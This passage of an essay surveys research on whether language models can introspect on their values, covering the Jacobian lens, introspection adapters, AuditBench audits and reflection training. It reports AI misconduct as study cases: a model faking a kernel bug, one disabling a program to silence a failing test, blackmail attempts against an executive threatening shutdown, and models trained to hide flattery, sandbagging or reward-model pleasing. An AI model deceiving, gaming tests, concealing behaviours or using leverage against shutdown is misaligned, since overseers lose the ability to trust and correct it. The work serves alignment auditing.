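These studies do not test whether a model can report how much weight it gives to conflicting moral considerations. An experimenter could adapt Plunkett and colleagues' method to test this, training a model to advise people according to random weights on candour, the user's distress, the company's instructions and the interests of third parties. Some weights should sound admirable and others should not, since the flattering bias might distort the reports. If the model accurately reported only the admirable weights, this would suggest biased reporting rather than a general inability to detect weights. The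 same weight on candour should also apply to decisions about business plans, medical results and job references, to test whether the model can report a tendency that covers all of them.

Testing reports about the value weights a model acquired in ordinary training would require a different comparison. The experimenter could choose two models that act differently in the same moral conflicts, and ask each about itself, the other model and assistants in general. If the models can report their own values, each should describe its own weights more accurately than the other model does. The experimenter could then change one model's value weights slightly by further training and ask again. A report based on the model's actual values should change too, whereas a description learned from text about AI assistants probably would not.

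These studies also do not test whether a model can tell which value influenced it on a particular occasion. When the reviewer leaves out a warning, it might say that it was sparing the user pain, following its instructions or trying to please. An experimenter could use injection to weaken the activations that represent the user's distress and check whether the warning returns. If it does, the distress was influencing the reply. She could then compare the reviewer's explanations before and after the change to see whether it stops mentioning distress.

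## Conflict between values inside a model

Suppose an experimenter weakens the activations that represent a user's distress, and the reviewer's missing warning comes back. The distress could have suppressed the warning in two ways. The reviewer may have weighed candour against kindness and given kindness more weight. Or it may have followed a single rule, "warn people unless they are upset", in which case candour had no influence on what it told upset users. Only a reviewer that weighs both has an *inner tension*, meaning two values active on the same occasion that favour incompatible actions. The difference matters because that reviewer still values candour towards people in distress, even when kindness outweighs it, whereas the rule includes no such concern.

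### Divided agents

Plato argued in the *Republic* that the same thing cannot do opposite things in the same respect, towards the same object and at the same time. He concluded that a thirsty man who refuses to drink must have at least two parts, one drawing him to the water and one holding him back. In another of his examples, Leontius notices corpses lying near an executioner. Leontius wants to look, but he is disgusted with himself and covers his face, until he gives in and runs up to the bodies, cursing his eyes. Plato's point about timing is useful even to people who doubt that souls have parts. A man who drinks on Monday and refuses on Tuesday may just not be thirsty on Tuesday, so his behavior doesn't show a conflict, but Leontius's does because he wants to look while he is covering his face.

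In the early 1990s, Frankfurt described ambivalence as a conflict within the will. Both sides must be the person's own, so an addict fighting a craving he has disowned is not ambivalent. They must also conflict by nature, not merely because of circumstances. That condition would exclude the reviewer, since candour and kindness clash only when the truth is painful. It seems too strict here, because circumstances cause many of the conflicts that trouble people most, such as having to break a promise in order to visit a sick parent. Frankfurt also allowed that the opposing tendencies can be unconscious, so an agent could be ambivalent without being able to report it.

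One side of a conflict may be a habitual reaction rather than a value. Tamar Gendler (2008) discusses visitors to a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon who believe it is safe but tremble anyway. She calls the automatic, habitual state behind the trembling an *alief*. The reviewer's consoling replies could come from a similar state if signs of distress trigger them automatically.

Schwitzgebel gives a reason to doubt that mixed behaviour involves two opposing states. In one of his examples, Juliet sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent, but her spontaneous reactions to her students favour some races over others. He thinks she is somewhere between believing in equality and not believing in it, so neither description is right. The reviewer might similarly be disposed to candour in some situations and not others, without having any opposing state.

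These accounts suggest three conditions for an inner tension between two tendencies. Both must be stable, so that each appears on many other occasions. Both must be active on the same occasion, and each must be strong enough to prevail without the other. The visitors on the walkway meet all three conditions, since their fear and their confidence are both lasting, both present, and each strong enough to determine what they do without the other. The conditions therefore identify a conflict, but we need further evidence to show that both sides of it are values.

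### Candour against kindness, or a single rule

Stability is the easiest condition to check. If its values are stable, the reviewer should also be candid in other tasks, such as writing job references, and kind when there is no bad news to hide, such as when a grieving user wants help with a spreadsheet.

Removing the distress would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because both predict that the reviewer would then warn roughly 90 of 100 users, as it does with calm users. They differ on whether the flaw still influences the reviewer while the user is upset. In the logistic choice model, candour had a weight of about 2.2 and distress about −2.6, which together produce 40 warnings per 100 distressed users. If making the flaw twice as serious doubles the weight of candour, the total rises from −0.4 to 1.8, and the expected number of warnings rises to 86 per 100.

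The single rule makes a different prediction. Under this rule, the reviewer ignores the flaw whenever it registers that someone is upset, so the 40 warnings to distressed users need an explanation. Perhaps the reviewer mistook 44 of the 100 for calm users and warned most of them. If so, a worse flaw could raise the number of warnings to 44 at most. The table also includes a reviewer that has no view about distressed users and in effect tosses a weighted coin.

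| Test with distressed users | Candour against kindness | "Warn people unless they are upset" | Weighted coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flaw | 40 warnings in 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Flaw twice as serious | 86 | 44 at most | 40 |
| The same message sent 100 times | A rate that depends on the flaw and the degree of distress | About 90 for some messages, none for others | About 40 for every message |

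A small additional reason can help distinguish an evenly balanced conflict from a coin toss. Suppose the user mentions that she signs the lease tomorrow, and that this adds 0.5 in favour of a warning. If the model's values conflict, the warning rate should rise from 40 to about 52 for distressed users, but only from 90 to about 94 for calm users, because their case is further from a tie. If the model were choosing at random for distressed users, their rate would stay at 40.

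It would also help to see what the reviewer does when it has a third option, such as booking the user a call with an accountant who will go through the rent with her. A reviewer that cares about both candour and kindness has a reason to comfort her now and book the call, and it should book fewer calls for people whose plans are sound. A reviewer that follows the rule has no such reason, because the rule no longer calls for disclosure once the user is upset.

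None of this behaviour would be conclusive, because a rule with enough conditions could match any set of trade-offs. Even the rule "warn upset people only about serious flaws" would produce more warnings as the flaw gets worse. Two weights would be a better explanation if they also predicted how the reviewer handles medical results and job references, while a rule needed a new clause for each. But whether the model computes two separate influences depends partly on its internal workings.

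### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a method for listing the words that a model's activations make it more likely to output, either immediately or later. The researchers worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

After the last layer, a language model multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix to score how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The *Jacobian lens* estimates how activations at an earlier layer tend to affect those scores.

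1. Choose a layer, and call its activations at token position t h(t). Calculate how much a tiny change in each of these numbers would change each of the final layer's numbers, f(t′), at the same position and at later ones. The resulting grid of rates is a Jacobian matrix, ∂f(t′)/∂h(t).
2. Average these matrices over many positions in a thousand samples of text similar to the model's training text. This gives one matrix for the layer:

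J = average of ∂f(t′)/∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

3. Take the activations h that the researcher wants to read, multiply them by J, rescale the result, and multiply it by W. A standard function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

4. Sort the vocabulary by these numbers and read the words at the top.

The averaging in step 2 is essential because, in a conversation about cafés, almost any pattern of activations might make the word "rent" more likely. Averaging over a thousand unrelated texts picks out the patterns that make the model more likely to say "rent" in general, even when it is not about to say the word.

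The method can detect steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. When Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens at the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the pattern for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6, so the model was using that representation to find its answer.

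### Reportable and automatic processing

At any moment, only about 25 of these word patterns are active above chance. Gurnee and colleagues use the term *J-space* for the part of a model's activity that a small combination of these patterns can reproduce. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations.

The model's reports nevertheless depend mostly on the small J-space part of its representations. The researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each concept into a J-space part, which held about 6 or 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. When they swapped the J-space part for that of another concept, the new word appeared among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, adjusted to the same strength, had this effect in only 5 per cent.

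Much of what the model does doesn't depend on the J-space. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its J-space. The model then called the language French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

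Information can also steer a model without entering the J-space. When the model continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have been tracking their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer.

A user's distress might shape a review in the same automatic way. Asking the reviewer about the distress could then bring it into the J-space, just as asking about line length brought in the numbers. But the reviewer could also answer from what it has learned about assistants in general, as the models in the self-prediction studies may have done.

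Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace*, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once, including speech. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison in an invited commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They point out that both systems have limited capacity and share their contents widely. But they note that the brain sustains its workspace through loops of activity, while a model passes information through its layers in one direction and loops only by reading back the text it has written.

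They also warn that access to some representations does not guarantee true explanations. In choice blindness, people defend choices they never made, and in earlier work at Anthropic, a model's explanation of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to the method it had used. Dehaene and colleagues suspect that the J-space has a similar weakness, though they think the evidence is still limited.

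Another of their doubts concerns *ignition*, the sudden switch through which information enters the workspace in the brain, with one interpretation winning completely. Gurnee and colleagues tested for something similar by feeding the model a blend of two country names. The early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations usually settled on one country. Dehaene and colleagues treat this as partial evidence of ignition. If competing values behaved the same way, a conflict could end before either side became reportable, and the model could report only the winner. However, two reasons can both apply, whereas a word normally refers to one country. When researchers told the model to think about two things at once, it could represent both.

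### Signs of conflict

The closest thing to direct evidence of conflict comes from making a model act against its preferences. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two outcomes, neither obviously right, such as better animal welfare and lower food prices. When it had a clear preference, they started its reply with the option it had rejected. Right after those words, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens.

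To test other explanations, the researchers began the reply with the preferred option, with a false statement such as a wrong capital city, or with a choice that was out of character for someone else, such as a campaigner against high living costs choosing more expensive food. "BUT" was much weaker in all three cases. It was also much weaker in the base model, the version before the training that turns it into an assistant. So the signal does not seem to be a general response to surprising text.

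The model's replies hardly reflected this conflict. In 88 per cent of cases, the model went on to argue for the option it had rejected, and in 11 per cent it stopped. It backtracked only once, to say that it had no preferences. When the forced words were false statements or unsuitable choices, by contrast, it nearly always corrected itself or stopped, and it defended them only 3 per cent of the time.

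This is good evidence that a preference can remain active while a model argues against it, but weaker evidence of a conflict between values, because the opposing influence was a few words written by the researchers and the model's tendency to continue a text coherently. That influence is more like Gendler's alief than like a value such as kindness. The researchers also don't report removing "BUT" to see whether anything changed, so "BUT" may have been a by-product of the mismatch and had no effect on the model's output.

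In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 was looking for a bug in the core of an operating system and couldn't find one, so it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model's reasoning turned towards this plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything that suggested deception. "Fake" then stayed prominent while the model wavered between inserting the bug and making another honest attempt to find one.

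Here the model considered two incompatible actions in a single episode. A concern for honesty could explain why it kept returning to the honest one, but so could a fear of being caught or a task description that asked for a real bug. The word "fake" shows that the model represented the deception, but not that the deception counted against the plan, since a forger also has to keep in mind that his work is fake. Similarly, the word "panic" doesn't show that the model felt anything. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that none of the findings reveal whether Claude feels anything.

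To show that both sides of a conflict have an influence, researchers have to remove one and see whether the other takes over. Dehaene and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which a model read a passage that implied an answer without naming it. For example, a passage about a trip with croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model then had to name either France or a different country. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for the implied answer in the earlier part of the workspace layers, the model could still name that answer, but when told to avoid it, it failed about five times as often. The early representation apparently helps the model hold back an answer that otherwise comes automatically. This is a good test of one side's influence, although the conflict is between a habit and an instruction rather than two values.

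In a test with higher stakes, Sonnet 4.5 managed a company's email and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional", and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the words that mark a scenario as artificial, it attempted blackmail in 13. Something in the model had therefore favoured blackmail without affecting its conduct.

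But the belief that a situation is staged is not a moral value, so the result does not show that blackmail was competing with one. The runs in which the model still refused are more relevant, because it usually argued that blackmail is wrong regardless of what happens to the model itself. A direct test would suppress the model's representations of that objection and count the blackmail attempts again. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed ethical concepts in other tests, including in a model they had trained to reflect on its principles, but not in the blackmail test.

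### What the lens can miss

The lens gives a list of words but doesn't show how they fit together, a basic limitation that matters especially for conflicts. Suppose it showed "honest", "rent" and "upset" while the reviewer was drafting a reply. The reviewer might be weighing honesty about the rent against upsetting the user, or noting that an honest person is upset about her rent. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a model may organise its concepts into relations that the lens can't detect.

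It is also limited to words that are single tokens. "Kind" probably is one, but "sparing her a shock tonight" isn't, and a consideration without a short name could be missing from the list or scattered across several words. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and don't know whether these contain noise or something they have failed to recognise. They also don't know how representations enter the J-space, or which tasks will depend on it. They warn that well-practised misconduct might bypass it, and the same could be true of well-practised kindness. A list with no conflict words is therefore poor evidence that the model has no conflict.

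In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues ask whether the reportable representations form a single system. They accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report. But these might become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another, for instance if some are used for arithmetic and others for creative writing. The commentators see signs of unity but are not convinced. If the representations are not unified, two considerations could appear in the lens at once without competing. They are in tension only if both affect the same decision, and only an experiment that changes the decision can show that they do.

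### Whether conflict is a defect

Many philosophers have seen inner conflict as something to overcome. Plato thought that the parts of a just person's soul are in harmony, and Frankfurt thought that people should want to be wholehearted. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz 2025) reports that the psychologist Joshua Greene applies a similar standard to machines. Greene thinks that people must make their values "clear and consistent" before building them into machines. On this view, an AI reviewer that weighs candour against kindness would show that people had not finished making their values consistent.

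Queloz disagrees with the assumption behind this. Truths about geography fit together, so someone who believes both that New York is east of San Francisco and that San Francisco is east of New York has made a mistake. But pluralists about value, including Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, hold that truths about what matters need not fit together. On their view, there are many distinct values, some cannot be fully realised together, and no common unit measures what someone loses by choosing one over another. Queloz gives truthfulness and kindness as an example. It may be true both that the café owner ought to hear about her rent and that she ought not to suffer another blow tonight, so noticing the conflict does not show that either belief is false.

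Queloz distinguishes two forms of conflict between values. In one, a single action has features that count for it and features that count against it, as when a warning is both candid and painful. In the other, an agent ought to do each of two things but can't do both, as when an adviser has promised her only free hour to two clients. In both cases, the agent has to judge which consideration matters more in the circumstances, and Queloz denies that the lack of a formula makes this judgement arbitrary.

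Utilitarians reply that the conflict is only apparent, because both considerations matter for their effects on wellbeing, which an agent can add up. On the Kantian view that Queloz describes, if an agent cannot fulfil a duty alongside a stronger one, the weaker one was never really a duty. An inner tension can still be useful on either view, because even if there is one right answer about the café owner, a reviewer needs to be sensitive to both her savings and her distress to find it.

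A pluralist can accept the choice model used for the reviewer, even though it puts candour and distress on one scale and so may seem to favour the utilitarians. The pluralist can treat the weights as a summary of how one reviewer decides one kind of case, and deny that the same ratio should hold for medical results or job references. An agent can also have consistent preferences while its values conflict. Someone who regularly chooses candour when another person's savings are at risk, and kindness when only that person's pride is, may never choose inconsistently, even though both values matter to the chooser each time.

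Huck Finn's case counts against the ideal of wholeheartedness. If he had agreed completely with his conscience, he would have turned Jim in. His conflict came from his bad upbringing, but it also allowed him to act better than his principles. A developer who trained every tension out of a model would be relying on the remaining value to be the right one in every situation the model might face.

Pluralism doesn't excuse instability, however. Queloz quotes Williams's remark that if someone's beliefs change too often for internal reasons, they are not beliefs but "something like propositional moods". The same seems true of values. If the reviewer put candour first for one wording of a message and kindness first for another, when nothing relevant had changed, it would have something closer to moods than to two values in tension. Queloz also thinks that conflict among values makes moral questions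 harder for language models, because they can't fill gaps in what they have learned by working out what would be consistent with the rest. He concludes that people should leave less of their practical deliberation to models.

Pluralism doesn't justify every pair of opposing tendencies either. Training on contradictory examples could leave a model with two habits that conflict for no good reason. If the reviewer withholds warnings because upset people give comforting replies better ratings, its conflict is between candour and approval, and nothing about the café owner's situation makes its approval rating worth protecting. If it is responding to her pain, a good adviser would feel the same pull towards gentleness. The adviser would let that pull affect when and how she mentioned the rent, but would still make sure that the owner heard about it before signing the lease.

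## Aligning a system whose values are hard to inspect

The company that sells the business-plan reviewer wants to know, before customers use it, whether it goes easy on frightened people. Asking the reviewer is the easiest way to find out, but its answer is much weaker evidence than it seems if the reviewer may have values it cannot report.

Suppose that 98 per cent of models without this tendency deny having it, and that 90 per cent of models with it deny it too. If the company initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the reviewer has the tendency, a denial should lower that estimate only to 48 per cent. A sincere denial isn't stronger evidence, because a model can be sincerely wrong about itself. An admission would raise the estimate to 83 per cent, but only because models without the tendency rarely claim to have it in this example.

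If the reviewer has the tendency and denies it, the denial is false, but it may not be a lie, because a liar believes that what she says is false. A developer who mistakes an error for a lie may train the model against deception when it wasn't deceiving anyone. If the developer instead dismisses a lie as an error, they may trust the model's other statements too much.

### Ignorance, confabulation and concealment

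A false self-description can arise in at least three ways. In *ignorance*, information about the tendency never reaches the processes that produce the self-description, so the model gives a stock answer. In *confabulation*, the model gives a specific explanation of its conduct that is not based on the real cause, like the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings. In *concealment*, the model has information that would support a true report, but something in it suppresses the report.

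Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, observe that models tend to answer general questions about themselves with stock claims such as "I am helpful and harmless", which they attribute to training in the assistant's character. They also explain that the usual methods for finding concealed knowledge assume that the model reveals it under some conditions, even if it usually suppresses it. For example, an auditor might write the first few words of the model's reply, or have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply.

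If a model keeps admitting to a tendency when an auditor writes the first words of its answer, it is more likely that the model was concealing that tendency. But an opening such as "Yes, when people are upset I tend to" could draw an admission from almost any model, so the auditor should try the same opening on a model known to lack the tendency.

Confabulation is easier to detect, because a specific explanation implies something about what would happen if the facts were different. If the reviewer says that it left out the rent because the plan was only a first draft, the company can send the plan again marked "final version". If the reviewer still leaves out the rent, the explanation was probably wrong. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations of models' behaviour with experiments of this kind. It also trains models to predict the results of such experiments on their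 own replies, but a much more capable model prepared the training data, so any improvement may come from imitating that model.

A deliberately misleading explanation would fail this test too, and researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish it from confabulation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires an introspective report to depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether the model's decision and its report about the decision share computational structure, which researchers can do without interpreting what the report says. If the decision and the report share little structure, the model is more likely to be ignorant or confabulating than hiding something.

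| What the company does | Ignorance | Confabulation | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the tendency in many ways | Stock answers such as "I am always honest" | Specific reasons, which may vary with the wording | The truth appears under some conditions |
| Changes the factor that the reviewer gives as its reason | Often there is no reason to test | The reviewer's conduct stays the same | The conduct stays the same if the stated reason is a cover |
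| Examines activations while the reviewer describes itself | Little sign of the tendency | Any sign of the tendency has no effect on the explanation | The tendency is represented, and weakening something else lets the true report through |

These explanations can also overlap. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave models hidden behaviours such as flattery and found that the models often admitted to them when asked. The researchers then rewrote the revealing answers and trained the models on the new versions. The models kept the behaviours but admitted to them much less. This fits the definition of concealment, because the models stopped reporting information they could once report. But they may only have learned which answers to give, without aiming to deceive anyone. The difference matters to a developer because a model that aims to deceive would try to evade tests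 it had never seen, while one that had only learned certain answers might reveal the behaviour when the question changed.

### Training a model to report its behaviour

A developer could try to give the model more access to its own tendencies. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers can attach to a model and later remove.

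1. Start from one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tune hundreds of copies to have different known behaviours. One copy adds mistakes when someone asks it to fix spelling, another plays down fire risks, and another always recommends the cheapest home.
2. Ask each copy general questions, such as whether it does anything unusual with certain kinds of prompt. Train a single adapter so that every copy, with the adapter attached, correctly describes its own behaviour. The copies' own weights stay fixed.
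3. Collect the adapter's reports on copies that step 2 left out, have another model score their accuracy, and train the adapter to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones.
4. Attach the adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it the same kind of question.

The same adapter has to produce different answers from different copies, so it must draw on something that differs between them. It also seems to bring out information the copies already contain more than it adds new information. In a smaller model, adding one fixed pattern to the activations at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports.

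Shenoy and colleagues then tried adapters on models quite unlike those in the training set.

| Models tested | Result with an adapter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 56 AuditBench models with hidden behaviours | An automated investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time | 53% with the next-best tool |
| Nine models that secretly answer encrypted harmful requests | Success in 57.8% of attempts | None given |
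| Two models that underperform on purpose | 33.0% of replies claimed some deliberate underperformance | 15.8% for other misbehaving models |
| One model that caters to its graders' biases | It admitted 16 of 52 behaviours | 2 without the adapter |
| Two models that already had the behaviour when the adapter's training began | 8% and 10% of reports were correct | 22% and 26% when the behaviour came later, and 0% without the adapter |

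The lead on AuditBench may be smaller than it looks, because Sheshadri and colleagues had reported a success rate of 58 per cent with their best tool. The result for deliberate underperformance is also weak evidence about any one model. A single claim of deliberate underperformance is about twice as likely from a model that underperforms on purpose as from one that doesn't, so it should raise the probability that the model is doing so from 50 to about 68 per cent.

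The last row of the table is the most relevant to values. An adapter learns to report what fine-tuning has added to a base model, but the values a company worries about may already be in the base model. In that case, the rate of correct reports fell by more than half. It stayed above zero, which is encouraging because an adapter might have treated anything present throughout its training as normal.

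The main drawback of introspection adapters is that they produce false reports. When Shenoy and colleagues attached an adapter to models without the behaviours it had learned about, it tended to describe those behaviours anyway. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested adapters on seven hidden behaviours in a different family of models. The rate of correct reports ranged from 100 per cent to zero, and where it was near zero, more than 95 per cent of the reports described the wrong behaviour.

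Kutsyk and Zieliński propose training an adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data. They record the model's activations just before it replies to the examples in that data and subtract its average activations for ordinary prompts. The difference roughly represents what the model learned to do. They then train the adapter to keep that pattern active while the model answers general questions about itself. The training also keeps the model describing the behaviour rather than performing it, since a model that has learned to switch to French might otherwise answer in French.

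This method detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the false reports. It requires the fine-tuning data, which a developer usually has but an outside auditor may not. It is also doubtful whether the result is introspection, because the researchers find the relevant pattern and put it where the model can use it in its report. Shenoy and colleagues don't claim to have produced introspection in the strict sense.

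The researchers in these experiments chose almost every behaviour in advance, whereas nobody deliberately taught the reviewer to be lenient. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied the side effects of fine-tuning. They downloaded 213 models that other people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and measured whether each complied with harmful requests more or less readily than the model it came from. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given area, such as cyberattacks.

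The hardest test used new models and new areas of harm. The team's improved adapter answered correctly 56 per cent of the time for Qwen models and 52 per cent for Gemma models. Always giving the most common answer in the training data would have scored 48 and 51 per cent. Without an adapter, the models scored 22 and 32 per cent, worse than random guessing. A simple probe of the activations did about as well as the adapters overall, and Yoshida and colleagues accept that these scores alone don't establish a clear practical advantage for adapters.

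Unlike a probe, however, an adapter lets the reviewer describe in words how it has changed. The company could use a report such as "I became gentler with upset users" to decide what to test, even if it couldn't rely on the report itself. Training a model to describe itself can change the conduct it describes, but because an adapter is removable, the company could train it without altering the reviewer that customers use. Only the reviewer with the adapter could then give such reports, and the one customers use would be no better at introspection than before.

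### Looking past what the model says

A developer can also treat the model's testimony as one clue among many. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues built a model to test this approach. They trained it to believe that reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training, have a fixed set of biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and replies that recommend bottled water. The model caters to these biases and hides this.

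Human research teams tried to uncover this hidden objective. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* later gave the same task to an automated investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and inspect the model's internal states. In one example, it suspected from the internal states that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this from the model's replies. The investigator uncovered the hidden objective.

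The introspection adapter did less well on a replica of this model. It reported 16 of the 52 behaviours but never reported that the model was trying to please reward models. A model may therefore be able to report many of its behaviours without reporting the aim that unites them. The business-plan reviewer might similarly report that it praises menus, adds encouragement and plays down rents, but not that it does all this to please people.

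The Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, came closer to revealing the hidden objective. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens as Marks's model began its replies, even when the question was about arithmetic. Neither word appeared when the lens was applied to a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to pick them out from ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

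AuditBench tests auditing on a wider range of models. Its 56 models combine 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of instilling them and two ways of training the model not to admit them. The behaviours include flattery, undue deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. A language model questions each target model and then makes ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeds if any guess is right.

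| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a pattern added to the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many openings for the target's replies, written by another model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages that the target generated | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many plain texts that the target continued | 58.0% |

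The investigator failed in 42 per cent of audits even with the best tool and ten guesses each time. Tools that inspect activations helped with some models but did worse overall than tools that only varied the prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce useful evidence and still not help, because the investigator neglected it or could not tell the evidence from noise.

The results depended heavily on how a model had acquired its behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time with models trained on documents, but its advantage largely disappeared with models that had learned from demonstrations and then received the stronger training against admissions. Reading descriptions of a behaviour may give a model words for it. The reviewer presumably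 learned its leniency from examples and ratings, which would make it one of the harder cases.

A failed audit can also mean that there was little to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. The paper's auditing method worked on all seven, but these models had the most obvious behaviours. A value that affects only close decisions would be much harder to find.

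An auditor who has a reference model, such as the version from before fine-tuning, can compare the fine-tuned model with it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' word probabilities, which exposes revealing words that the fine-tuned model would almost never output. If fine-tuning made the reviewer lenient, words of comfort might stand out. The auditor would still have to work out whether the comfort came from kindness or a wish for approval, and couldn't do that from a record of behaviour alone.

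### Making conduct follow words

*Counterfactual reflection training*, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced alongside the Jacobian lens, changes how a model acts by training what it would say. Adapters and audits, by contrast, are meant to describe values the model already has. The idea is that if a model reasons with representations of things it could say, teaching it to state certain principles when interrupted should affect how it acts without interruption.

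1. The researchers took ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's training environments, had Claude Haiku 4.5 begin each one, and stopped it at a random point. In one case, it had already disabled part of a program to silence a failing test.
2. At that point they inserted a question, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that guides Claude's training, and had it write a reflection that applied the relevant ones to the task.
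4. They removed the principles and fine-tuned the model to produce the reflection from the task and the question alone. They did not train it on any better way of doing the task.

They then tested the model's honesty without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to summarise work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, so it inserted one to report. In the other, the model played a professional role, such as a legal assistant, with hidden instructions to mislead the user. Another language model scored the replies from 0 for full honesty to 1 for outright deception.

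| Average dishonesty score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on a fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| The same, with ethical representations removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Professional roles with deceptive instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| The same, with ethical representations removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After the training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" appeared in the lens more often while the model read the test. The researchers then suppressed the patterns for these and related words. In the bug test, this closed about five-sixths of the gap between the trained and untrained models, so the new representations seem to account for most of the improvement. In the role-playing test, it made both models more deceptive and closed only about a quarter of the gap, so much of the improvement there must have come from something the researchers did not suppress.

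This training brings the model's conduct into line with what it would say, which resembles Moran's idea that an avowal can be a commitment. A developer could therefore make a model's self-description more accurate without teaching the model to detect its values. But the tests covered honesty about faked work and obedience to deceptive instructions. It is less clear whether the reviewer would become franker with frightened owners, since it might reflect sincerely on honesty and still conclude that kindness mattered more that evening.

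Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives reasons for the values it asks for, and the reflections also applied reasons to particular tasks instead of reciting rules. Reasons could help with cases that nobody foresaw. A reviewer that had learned only the rule "mention fatal flaws" might point them out to the owner of a café that had already closed. One that had also learned that the rule exists to stop people losing their savings could omit the warning, because it would no longer serve that purpose. The experiment compared the model before and after training, so it can't show whether reasons worked better than rules alone would have. A constitution states what developers hope a model will value, so they still need audits to find out whether the model holds those values.

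### Whether safe values must be articulate

Some people will conclude that a safe system must be able to state its values, because stated values are open to criticism. In the experiments on moral judgement, some participants dropped a distinction once they noticed they had relied on it. If the reviewer said "I don't give bad news to people who are upset", the company would see the problem immediately and could correct that one policy without making the reviewer blunter with everyone.

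A stated value also has implications for cases that nobody has tested. The company can check two hundred reviews, but customers will send plans and problems it never imagined. An unstated concern may disappear in such cases without warning, as Huck's concern for Jim did once Tom Sawyer arrived. A developer might worry that a model with good habits but no principles would fail in the same way.

However, a system may not need to be able to explain its values to act on them reliably. Cyclists turn safely without knowing how they do it. A reviewer that warned 95 of every 100 users, whatever their mood, would be safer than the present one even if it could say nothing about honesty. If Huck had followed his stated principles, he would have sent Jim back to slavery. Relying on stated values is particularly risky with language models, because they can produce an admirable statement of values whether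 or not it has anything to do with how they act.

Correcting what a model says about itself can even make matters worse. The AuditBench models learned to stop admitting their behaviours but went on displaying them. If the company penalised the reviewer for saying that it softened bad news, the reviewer might stop saying so but soften bad news as much as before. Requiring a good self-description for release would create the same danger, because training can satisfy that requirement without improving the model's conduct.

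Most of the benefits of putting a model's values into words don't depend on the model doing it. If an auditor writes down that the reviewer withholds fatal flaws from about 60% of distressed users, people can criticise that policy, correct it and predict where else it will cause harm. The model's own statements would add most where no auditor is present, such as when an AI agent works alone on an unfamiliar task, but only if they predicted what the model does. To test this, a researcher could ask the model for its principle, have someone who has never seen the model's record use that principle to predict its choices in new cases, and check whether those predictions are more accurate than ones made without the principle.

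### Values after release

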